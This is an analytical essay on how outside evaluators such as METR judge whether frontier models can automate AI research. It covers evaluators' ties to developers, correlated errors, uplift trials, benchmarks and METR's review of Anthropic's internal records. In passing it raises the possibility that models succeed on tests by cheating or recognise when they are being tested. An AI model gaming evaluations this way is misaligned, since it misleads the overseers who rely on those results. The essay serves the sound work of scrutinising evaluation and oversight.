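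This reluctance need not involve dishonesty, because an assessor can say nothing. Suppose that twelve assessors study a model, and six agree with the developer that it is safe while six have doubts. If three of the doubters decide that the matter is not worth a quarrel and publish nothing, readers will see six assessors who agree and three who don't. Opinion will appear to favor the developer by two to one when it was evenly split, even though everyone who published was sincere.

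Dependence on access mostly makes verdicts too reassuring. An evaluator who fears losing access has a reason to soften criticism, and one who gets little time or data may miss an ability the model has. Poor access can also lead evaluators to overrate a model, for example if they can't read the reasoning that would show it succeeded by cheating. Some evaluators may also refuse to give a reassuring verdict when the evidence is thin.

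Several of these pressures would therefore make assessors more likely to judge that a model is below a threshold, whether or not it is. This kind of bias most weakens a unanimous "below" judgment as evidence.

### The dispute over independence

An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has made the fullest case that evaluators are too close to the companies. The adviser objected mainly to the overall pattern of ties, and thought a couple of senior people with industry experience would have been acceptable, even useful. The adviser argued that if evaluators and developers share a culture, they will have the same biases, worry about the same failures and test for the same things. If they share friends, evaluators will want their findings to look reasonable to people at the companies. If they share a job market, criticism of a company could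 damage an evaluator's career.

The adviser also reported that insiders had said they would lose access to AI companies' models if they publicly criticised the companies. The insiders are anonymous, so nobody else can check what they said. METR, however, has criticised evidence from a company that gives it access, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

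The adviser also argued that evaluators keep quiet about human extinction. A Google search for "extinction" found two results on METR's website, one on Apollo's and none on the UK institute's. But counting one word is a poor measure of this. METR states plainly in its description of its mission that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people.

Several people defended the evaluators, arguing that expertise in AI safety is rare, so some overlap in staff is unavoidable. Financial regulators in the United States also hire from the firms they regulate, because those firms employ the people who understand the markets. One commenter thought critics should point to specific decisions the evaluators had got wrong, because a person's former employers and associates are weak evidence of bias. The adviser replied that outsiders have to use weak evidence when companies reveal so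 little about themselves.

The comparison with financial regulators is a good argument against the view that assessors should never hire from AI companies. It doesn't address the concern about shared culture, since bank regulators who all trained at banks could also overlook the same risk. A commenter who sided with the adviser gave this concern more weight and wanted to see a competent evaluation team with no connection to the existing social circle.

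Such a team would probably make more mistakes at first, and the formula for dependent estimates gives an idea of how much that matters. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.6, adding a seventh insider raised the effective number of assessors only from 1.5 to 1.52. Suppose the seventh assessor is instead an outsider whose typical error is twice an insider's but uncorrelated with the insiders' errors. The outsider's error variance is then four times an insider's, so the outsider counts as a quarter of an independent insider and raises the effective number to 1.75.

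The less accurate outsider adds about twelve times as much as another expert insider, provided that whoever combines the estimates gives the outsider a suitably low weight. If the correlation between insiders' errors were only 0.1, the seventh insider would add 0.375 and be the better choice. Whether to go outside the field therefore depends on how strong that correlation is, which can't be worked out from a list of the insiders' former employers.

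### How to measure the effect

The overlap in staff and funding is well documented, but nobody appears to have measured how it affects verdicts. The effect would be hard to measure from published verdicts. If assessors with close ties to a company gave it more favorable verdicts, the ties might have influenced them, or the company might have picked people who already agreed with it, since companies choose many of their assessors. These assessors may also have seen better evidence, which could make their verdicts more accurate.

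An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would prepare files of evidence about AI models, including test scores, transcripts and interviews. They would remove the names of the models and companies, then add the developer's name and conclusion to a random half of the files. People from the existing assessors would estimate the probability that each model was below a threshold, and so would a second group with relevant skills but no ties to the field, such as statisticians and aviation safety engineers.

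If the assessors moved further towards the developer's conclusion than the outsiders did, deference would be a likely cause. If the two groups gave different answers even without seeing the conclusion, the cause would more likely be what they knew or assumed. To find out which group was right, the researchers would need files on older models whose abilities have since become clear, with enough details changed that nobody would recognise the models. They could then calculate how strongly errors were correlated within each group, which is the r in the formula.

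The experiment would have to be fairly large. If 60% of verdicts were reassuring when reviewers didn't see the developer's conclusion, and 75% were when they did, researchers would need about 150 independent verdicts under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Assessors have published far too few verdicts for researchers to detect such a difference in past records. In an experiment, each reviewer could judge a dozen or more files, some with the conclusion and some without, which would reduce the number of reviewers needed.

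The experiment could not measure evaluators' fear of losing access to a model, because none of its participants would risk losing it. A separate study could ask evaluators to give their draft verdicts to a third party before the company reviewed them, and compare the drafts with the published versions. Outsiders could then check statements such as METR's that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions. The study would still miss any criticism that evaluators chose not to write down.

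## Results from methods built differently

If the assessors agreed only because they shared a method, other methods should give different answers. Since 2025, researchers have timed people working with and without AI, asked experts to judge AI's work, and calculated time horizons for fields other than software. Each of these studies avoids some of the common sources of error, but not all.

Methods built differently can agree on how fast AI systems are improving and still differ widely on how much those systems can do now, because an error that changes every model's result by the same percentage doesn't change the measured rate of improvement.

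### Timing people with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a trial whose result seemed to contradict METR's own chart. Experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone may use and change, chose tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to make them faster.

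The trial did not use METR's task suite, human baselines or fitted curve, and no program marked the work. The tasks were real jobs, so they gave the models little sign of a test. But the trial measured how much AI helped an expert who already knew the code, not what AI can do alone. A model can complete many tasks by itself and still slow down someone who has to write its instructions, wait for it and check the result.

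METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers returning from the first trial completed tasks in 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits completed them in 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks these figures understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those METR surveyed held back some of their tasks. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If this developer had one such task and nine others that took 4 hours each with or without AI, using AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 38, a saving of 32%. A trial that left out the long task would show no saving.

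METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people further. Some developers found it hard to record their time because they did other work while an AI agent ran.

Taking both intervals at face value, a change as large as the one from 19% slower to 18% faster would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the true effect had stayed the same. However, this assumes that the two trials measured the same thing. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* notes that repeated trials in medicine and economics often give different results. If trials of AI tools vary as much, a repeat of the first one could have found that developers took anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI, even with no progress in AI. METR believes, partly from talking to participants, that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it regards the trial as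 very weak evidence of how much more.

Studies can avoid the refusals by giving every participant AI and comparing models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). METR randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

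The pilot needed no estimates of how long the task takes people without AI. It shared one weakness with METR's suite, which is that a computer can easily measure the result, in this case how fast a script runs. It covered a single task, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its main research. The factor of 1.8 does not apply to research as a whole. If work like this took up 30% of a researcher's week and nothing else changed, the week's work would go only about 1.15 times as fast.

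### Work that people judge

Nearly all task suites rely on automatic marking, so it matters whether people would accept the work that a program accepts. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) addressed this directly for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects in which a program runs tests on each solution. A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.

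The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reported that METR had four maintainers of three of these projects review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the code was badly written, some broke other parts of the project, and some didn't do its main job.

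The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Unlike human contributors, they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so METR did not conclude that they were incapable of writing acceptable code.

A stricter standard can shorten a time horizon a great deal. The model in the earlier example has a horizon of one hour and β = 1. If reviewers rejected 20% of its passing solutions at every task length, it would have to pass the tests 62.5% of the time for half of its work to be acceptable, and its horizon would fall to 36 minutes. If they rejected 40%, the horizon would be 12 minutes. If they rejected half, no more than half of its work would be acceptable at any task length.

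The doubling time would stay the same if reviewers rejected the same share of every model's work and the models' curves were equally steep, but not if the rejected share changed over time. According to daily.dev's summary of the study, METR found some evidence of such a change, as the work may have improved more slowly in the maintainers' judgment than in the test scores. This finding was weaker than the main one.

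The update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 included tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Models failed to design a useful evaluation and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They had improved, though. According to Newsroom America, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who did not contribute to the update, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

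METR had seen something similar in June, when Mythos 5 attempted a separate open-ended research task. METR thought the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. But METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and its own staff judged the evaluation designs. Researchers elsewhere might have found some of the designs useful, or rejected the one METR thought borderline.

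Evidence from political science is consistent with this. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. In January Hall was impressed that AI could carry out a self-contained empirical study, but by November that seemed almost trivial.

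Hall and Myers also mention an analysis that reached a different conclusion. It found that AI's ability to direct its own research had doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeded that of human experts. Whether models lack judgement may therefore depend on the kind of judgement being tested.

### Freelance projects and ordinary office work

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built the Remote Labor Index from jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do. Its 240 projects include architecture, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours per project. An AI agent attempts the whole project, and a human evaluator compares the result with a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the agent succeeds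 only if its work is at least as good as the professional's.

At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Eight months later, in July 2026, Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1%, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The top score doubled about every three months. Some of the increase may have come from better scaffolds, which the Center for AI Safety introduced along with the newer models.

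The scores are far lower than METR's chart would suggest. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. With β = 1, its odds of success on a 25-hour task would be 12/25, or a 32% success rate. It succeeded on 4.17% of the projects, which corresponds to a horizon of about an hour. These estimates assume every project takes 25 hours. A mix of lengths with the same average would raise the predicted success rate and widen the gap.

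Much of the gap probably comes from the kind of work, since many of the projects involve images, video or 3D models. The standard is also higher. The index may even overstate how much of a freelancer's job AI can do. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do the whole job.

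*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of work. It examined whether AI suddenly becomes able to do a narrow set of tasks or improves gradually at many tasks at once. It used over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Most of the progress was gradual and broad.

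Kwa described a tendency among people who build AI benchmarks to choose tasks that models are about to master. Using O*NET helps with this problem because the Department of Labor compiled the catalogue for other reasons. However, Mertens and colleagues included only tasks that a language model could attempt, so their result doesn't extend to physical work or to jobs that depend on seeing a screen.

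### Time horizons in other fields

Models are much worse at some of that excluded work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time horizon to nine benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, science, robotics and self-driving. For science questions, maths contests and competitive programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more that were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, in which a model works from what appears on a screen.

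At a doubling time of seven months, a factor of 40 to 100 is about three to four years of progress, yet the fields were improving at broadly similar rates. The gap could be even larger for physical tasks: in a discussion of the measure's limits for METR, Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about 2 minutes.

Since most of these benchmarks were new to METR's analysis, badly built tasks in its own suite can't explain the similar growth rates. But METR still used the time horizon as its measure, often with cruder information about how long the tasks take people. If that measure exaggerates progress, it could have done so in every field.

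OpenAI's results on SWE-Lancer, a set of priced freelance programming jobs, cast more doubt on the measure. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. If price is a good guide to how long a job takes, then longer jobs were no harder for the models. In the time horizon formula, β would then be zero and the success rate would be the same at every length, so there would be no horizon to calculate.

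The price may instead be a poor guide to length, for example because some clients pay more for urgent work. Kwa had no explanation for the result. The relationship between length and difficulty remains strong in METR's own tasks, but this result is a reason not to assume that it holds everywhere.

In April 2026, METR announced early results from another benchmark, MirrorCode, in which AI agents completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. Two months earlier, METR's chart had shown an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. A model's ability on one kind of long task can be a very poor guide to its ability on another.

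### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys need no task suite or scoring program, but they depend on people's guesses about how their work would have gone without AI. METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The averages were slightly higher, 1.6 to 2.1, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR was sceptical that the effect was this large.

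The 2025 trial is a good reason for scepticism, because the developers expected AI to help but it slowed them down. People can also be right about how much time they saved and still misjudge its value. An engineer might use AI to make a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. The speed-up is tenfold, but if the chart was never worth ten hours of work, the gain in value is much smaller. METR therefore distinguishes between speed-up on the tasks people did before they had AI, speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work.

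*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 600 scientists, who said they saved nearly 7 hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would make them about 1.2 times as fast. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, so faster work at one stage may only move the delay to the next.

Both surveys suggest that AI is useful. But if people generally overestimate how much AI helps them, both surveys exaggerate the benefit, and surveying more people would not correct the error.

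### Where the methods agree

The table compares the studies that bear on both questions.

| Study | Who ran it | Common sources it avoids | How fast AI is improving | What AI can do now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer trials, 2025 and 2026 | METR | Task suite, human baselines, curve, automatic marking | Better than in early 2025, on weak evidence | Cuts task time by 4% to 18%, probably an underestimate |
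| Maintainers' review, 2026 | METR | METR's tasks, curve, reliance on automatic marking | Possibly slower than test scores suggest | About half of the code that passes tests is acceptable |
| Judgement tasks, November 2026 | Kinniment and colleagues | Automatic marking | Better than a year earlier | No useful evaluation designs |
| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | Center for AI Safety, Scale Labs | METR's tasks, curve, automatic marking | Top score up from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months | Matches a professional on 16.1% of projects |
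| Political science research, November 2026 | Hall and Myers | METR's tasks, curve | Better than in January | Good study designs, weaker choice of questions |
| Horizons in other fields, July 2025 | METR | Reliance on METR's tasks | Similar doubling times in most fields | Horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use |
| Survey of technical staff, early 2026 | METR | Task suite, curve, automatic marking | Respondents expected larger gains later | Work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, by their own account |

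All of these methods are consistent with AI systems getting better, and most of the ones that give a rate suggest rapid improvement. Faults in METR's task suite or curve are therefore very unlikely to be the only reason its chart rises.

It is less clear that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, which mostly covered programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2. Epoch AI warned that progress might not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check. The maintainers' review is weak evidence for the same point.

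The methods' results differ much more on what AI can do now. Models tend to do best where the goal is clear and a program can check the answer, and worse where they have to choose the goal, work with images or satisfy a human judge. OpenAI has reported that its models also do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original suite.

Models usually look less capable when tested with methods that avoid automatic marking, so these methods mostly support the conclusion that models cannot yet automate AI research. But the low scores could also mislead, because a model doesn't need to edit video to speed up AI research, and one that fails on its first attempt might succeed after some feedback.

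Low scores can also go out of date quickly. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds that the best agent would succeed on a project rose about 7.5-fold in eight months. Another eight months at that rate would take the success rate from 16% to about 59%.

METR ran five of the seven studies in the table, so the studies differ more in their methods than in their staff. If METR's staff misunderstand what makes AI research difficult, they could have chosen the wrong tasks or questions each time. But they don't seem to favour one conclusion. METR published the 19% slowdown and the maintainers' rejections, which both suggest AI is less useful in practice than METR's chart might lead people to think.

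The Remote Labor Index took its material from the freelance market, Hall and Myers took theirs from political science, and Mertens and colleagues took theirs from a government catalogue. The three studies had separate research teams, and all found that AI was improving, so METR's choices are unlikely to explain the improvement in its own results.

These groups have some ties to the field and to the developers. The Center for AI Safety works on many of the same risks as METR, and Scale Labs belongs to an AI company. Neil Thompson of MIT worked on both the O*NET study and the survey of scientists, and the survey was a joint project with Google and Google DeepMind. The groups also test models from many of the same companies, so models that recognise tests could mislead them too.

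None of the three measured how much of AI research a model could do by itself. They provide good outside evidence that AI is improving across many kinds of work, but the assessors still depend mainly on METR and the developers for evidence of its present ability to automate AI research.

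## Evidence from inside companies, and where assessors disagreed

Over the past year METR has seen more and more of Anthropic's internal records. It first read unredacted drafts of two reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a catastrophe, for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). By the autumn of 2026 METR was interviewing Anthropic's researchers and analysing data on unreleased models. If METR had agreed with Anthropic only because it knew too little to object, this access should have led to more disagreement.

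### METR's objections to the February report

In February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, so it concluded that the model could not automate research in those fields either, and that the risk was very low.

Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the first step relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR obtained the questions. The most important one asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could still have reported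 that none of them thought the model met the threshold.

Five employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them what they had meant and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or, on reflection, thought less of the model. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted this missing answer as a "no".

Following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. If three people had overrated the model by mistake and three had underrated it, the follow-ups could have corrected only the first three. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had read only summaries of the conversations. It also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged low answers, since one heading was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

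In the original version of its review, published in May, METR wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". METR still accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and the model's record in public use. A fault in Anthropic's survey could not have affected that evidence, so on this step METR's verdict added independent support to Anthropic's.

METR thought AI research was probably a good early proxy for other fields, but that Anthropic should have argued for this. METR did not investigate this assumption in depth because it lacked expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. If the assumption is false, METR and Anthropic could both be wrong about those fields for the same reason.

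### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assessed research acceleration at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so its evidence about them came from Anthropic's records and staff.

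METR's headline estimate is that capabilities on well-specified tasks were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the team agreed with it, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

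METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

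Readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the May review but removed nothing from it. In November it redacted most of METR's best evidence. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

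Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to speed up. Since McCandlish and METR had seen the same records, their agreement adds little evidence that the conclusions are right. METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders who saw it might have disagreed with both METR and McCandlish.

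### How the index gives a figure of 1.9

Anthropic built its index on Epoch AI's method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* introduced. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the method uses item response theory, a statistical technique for comparing test-takers who answered different questions. It places models and benchmarks on one scale, even if no model has taken every benchmark. In its simplest form:

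ln(s / (1 − s)) = C − D

Here s is a model's score on a benchmark, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The full method also lets benchmarks differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones.

Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 0. The first model scores 50% on it, so its capability is 0. A second model scores 88% on A, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on a harder benchmark, B, so B's difficulty is 3. A third model takes only B and scores 73%, so its capability is 4. If the models appeared a year apart, capability rose steadily by 2 points a year.

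METR estimated the acceleration by comparing how fast Anthropic's index scores rose before and after October 2025. It included unreleased models, dating them by when most of Anthropic's employees gained access. According to Mowshowitz, these models raised the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. With only the public models, one could argue that the scores jumped once, when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace.

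METR did its own analysis of the trend, so it could have caught a mistake in how Anthropic fitted its curves. It had much less chance of catching a mistake in the benchmark scores, because Anthropic supplied them and both analyses relied on them.

Training towards the benchmarks could distort the index. If Anthropic had trained the third model on problems like those in B, and its score had risen from 73% to 88% with no wider improvement, its capability would come out as 5. The yearly gains would then be 2 and 3, and progress would seem to have sped up by half. If every model had received the same boost, B would have looked easier and the trend would not have changed. So it matters whether Anthropic's training has drawn closer to its benchmarks over time.

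The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores relative to Epoch AI's index. METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers, and it considered two explanations. One was the opposite, that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The other was that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, in which case the 1.9 figure is partly an artefact.

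When models have nearly solved a benchmark, a few questions with wrong answer keys could also noticeably change a strong model's score, because in the formula above a rise from 98% to 99% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. Such faults are common. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI had just reviewed eight benchmarks and graded three as flawed and one as sound, with too little information to judge the other four. Anthropic's index may not include any of these benchmarks.

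The index also has no natural unit. Three models released a year apart might score 100, 110 and 130, so the rate of progress would have doubled in the second year. Under a different assumption about how much harder the hardest benchmarks are, the same models might score 100, 110 and 121, and the rate would have barely increased. When METR varied its assumption about how difficulty is distributed, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The narrower interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

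Even if the index is right, a faster rise doesn't show that AI caused it. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its own index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. AI doing research contributed little to that acceleration. It also made METR's baseline period fast compared with earlier years. However, Anthropic progressed rather slowly for part of that baseline period, which would make the later acceleration look bigger.

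People can easily count the index twice without noticing. In an example from earlier in 2026, given in a discussion on Benjamin Todd's newsletter, outside analysts had placed Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's version appeared to show six months of progress in about two months. Both results used the same data points from Anthropic, even though they looked like two conflicting measurements.

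### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster. According to Benzinga (2026), it did not think the work was going twice as fast as without AI, though it had become less confident of this as its tests stopped capturing improvements. The private version of the report gave an estimate of just under twice as fast. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

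METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The two organisations disagreed about how to describe Anthropic's number, and METR had no separate measurement to compare with it.

In the November review, METR thought that Anthropic's low-risk July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Around the same time, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) took the view that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project and had not seen the redacted evidence.

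One difficulty is that "twice as fast" can refer to two different baselines. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's threshold compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI has to be a plausible cause of the difference. In August, Anthropic instead compared the speed of its research with what that speed would be now without AI.

With METR's central estimates, these comparisons give different results. If the earlier rate of progress is 1, the current rate is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the rate without AI would be 1.2, assuming the contributions add up. Progress has doubled, but AI has made it only about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic could therefore have met its threshold while its August statement remained true, if its fastest earlier rate was close to METR's baseline.

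### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google reached a quite different conclusion. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some components of the work, with people still involved. Both can be true, because speeding up part of the work may do little to speed up the whole. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's new model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

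OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is somewhere between Google's view and METR's. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, and many felt that AI agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress". But the company did not expect overall progress to keep pace with those measures, because research has many bottlenecks. A follow-up on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), added results from OpenAI's own version of the capability index to its counts of code and experiments.

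| Source | Finding | Compared with | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | Research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast | The same research without AI | Internal indicators |
| OpenAI, September | Agents are meaningfully accelerating research | Earlier in 2026 | Code, experiments, staff impressions |
| Google, October | No significant end-to-end acceleration | Google's earlier trend | Internal index, human involvement in code changes |
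| METR, November | Anthropic's capabilities advancing about twice as fast | March 2024 to October 2025 | Anthropic's index, redacted evidence |

The companies may really differ. Anthropic could have found more effective ways to use AI in research. METR's lower figure for all developers together is consistent with other companies having sped up less. If so, the difference has not yet left Google far behind on released models. In October, Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's public index, with both slightly below the leaders.

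Different methods could also explain the gap. Each company's index uses its own mix of benchmarks, and a company that had been improving slowly will show more acceleration than one that had been improving quickly, even if both now improve at the same rate. Someone could test this by scoring Google's models, including unreleased ones, on Anthropic's benchmarks and fitting the trend in the same way. If the gap disappeared, the difference in methods would explain it.

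Google's position has since become less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with a report that found no significant acceleration a month earlier, unless Kavukcuoglu meant newer models or was using the term loosely for any help that AI gives in building its successors. No outside assessor has published a study of Google's records like the one METR made of Anthropic's, so outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate.

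There is also some evidence that the indexes overstate progress on real work. Naam found that between June and October, the length of task OpenAI's models could complete in the company's own work grew much more slowly than extrapolations from Epoch AI's index and METR's chart would predict. Anthropic's index could therefore be rising at twice its old rate while the models' usefulness to its researchers grows more slowly.

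### What METR's staff had expected

Mowshowitz was surprised that the result surprised METR. He wrote that its team "did not expect substantial acceleration". He also noted that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Other evidence suggests that expectations in the field were low. In METR's survey of technical staff last spring, its own employees gave some of the lowest estimates of how much AI helped them (METR, 2026). In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff four times as fast.

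METR's staff did not all agree, though. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In July, Kwa (2026) argued that if the code was of similar quality, this implied that AI had more than doubled each researcher's output, but noted that others at METR disagreed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

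Some of these estimates are closer than they look, because making researchers faster speeds up progress by a smaller factor. Cotra explains that progress comes from both better methods and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally, doubling the rate of total progress while compute grows at the same rate requires tripling the rate of progress in methods, since 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling progress in methods takes 3², or nine, times as much labour.

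By the same reasoning, for overall progress to reach 1.3 times its old rate, progress in methods must reach 1.6 times and labour about 2.6 times. If Greenblatt's forecast was about overall progress, Greenblatt and Kwa could both have been right.

Cotra's best guess is that Anthropic's researchers would need to be about ten times as fast to explain METR's result, partly because new ideas get harder to find. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. The match is weaker support than it appears, because the nine in the calculation above becomes about five if labour matters twice as much as experiments, and 27 if it matters half as much. People have also misjudged how much AI speeds them up before.

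If METR's staff did expect little acceleration, their shared background can't easily explain why they found a lot of it, because bias towards their expectations would have led them to report a smaller number.

But METR's staff also moved towards the view of Anthropic, the company they were assessing, on evidence that Anthropic had supplied. Selective or flawed records could have the same effect as good evidence. Suppose an evaluator thought there was a 10% chance that progress had doubled, and raised that to 70% after the visit. To justify that change, the evidence would have to be about 21 times as likely if progress had doubled as if it had not. The public index figures seem too uncertain for that, so much of the justification would have to come from evidence that Anthropic redacted. Outsiders therefore can't check whether METR changed its mind by the right amount.

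METR's report has since changed other people's minds. After going through the argument step by step in *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner. Davidson became only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it down. Davidson's new forecast and Cotra's both depend on METR's report, which depends on Anthropic's data, so an error in that data would affect all three.

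### Disagreements about the same data

METR publicly criticised Anthropic despite its ties to the company. It did so in May, when Anthropic could have blocked the review, and again in November, although it acknowledged that it could lose future access for criticising redactions. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, which METR disclosed, and a colleague checked that person's work. But METR never rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, so it is unclear how either organisation would handle a more serious disagreement.

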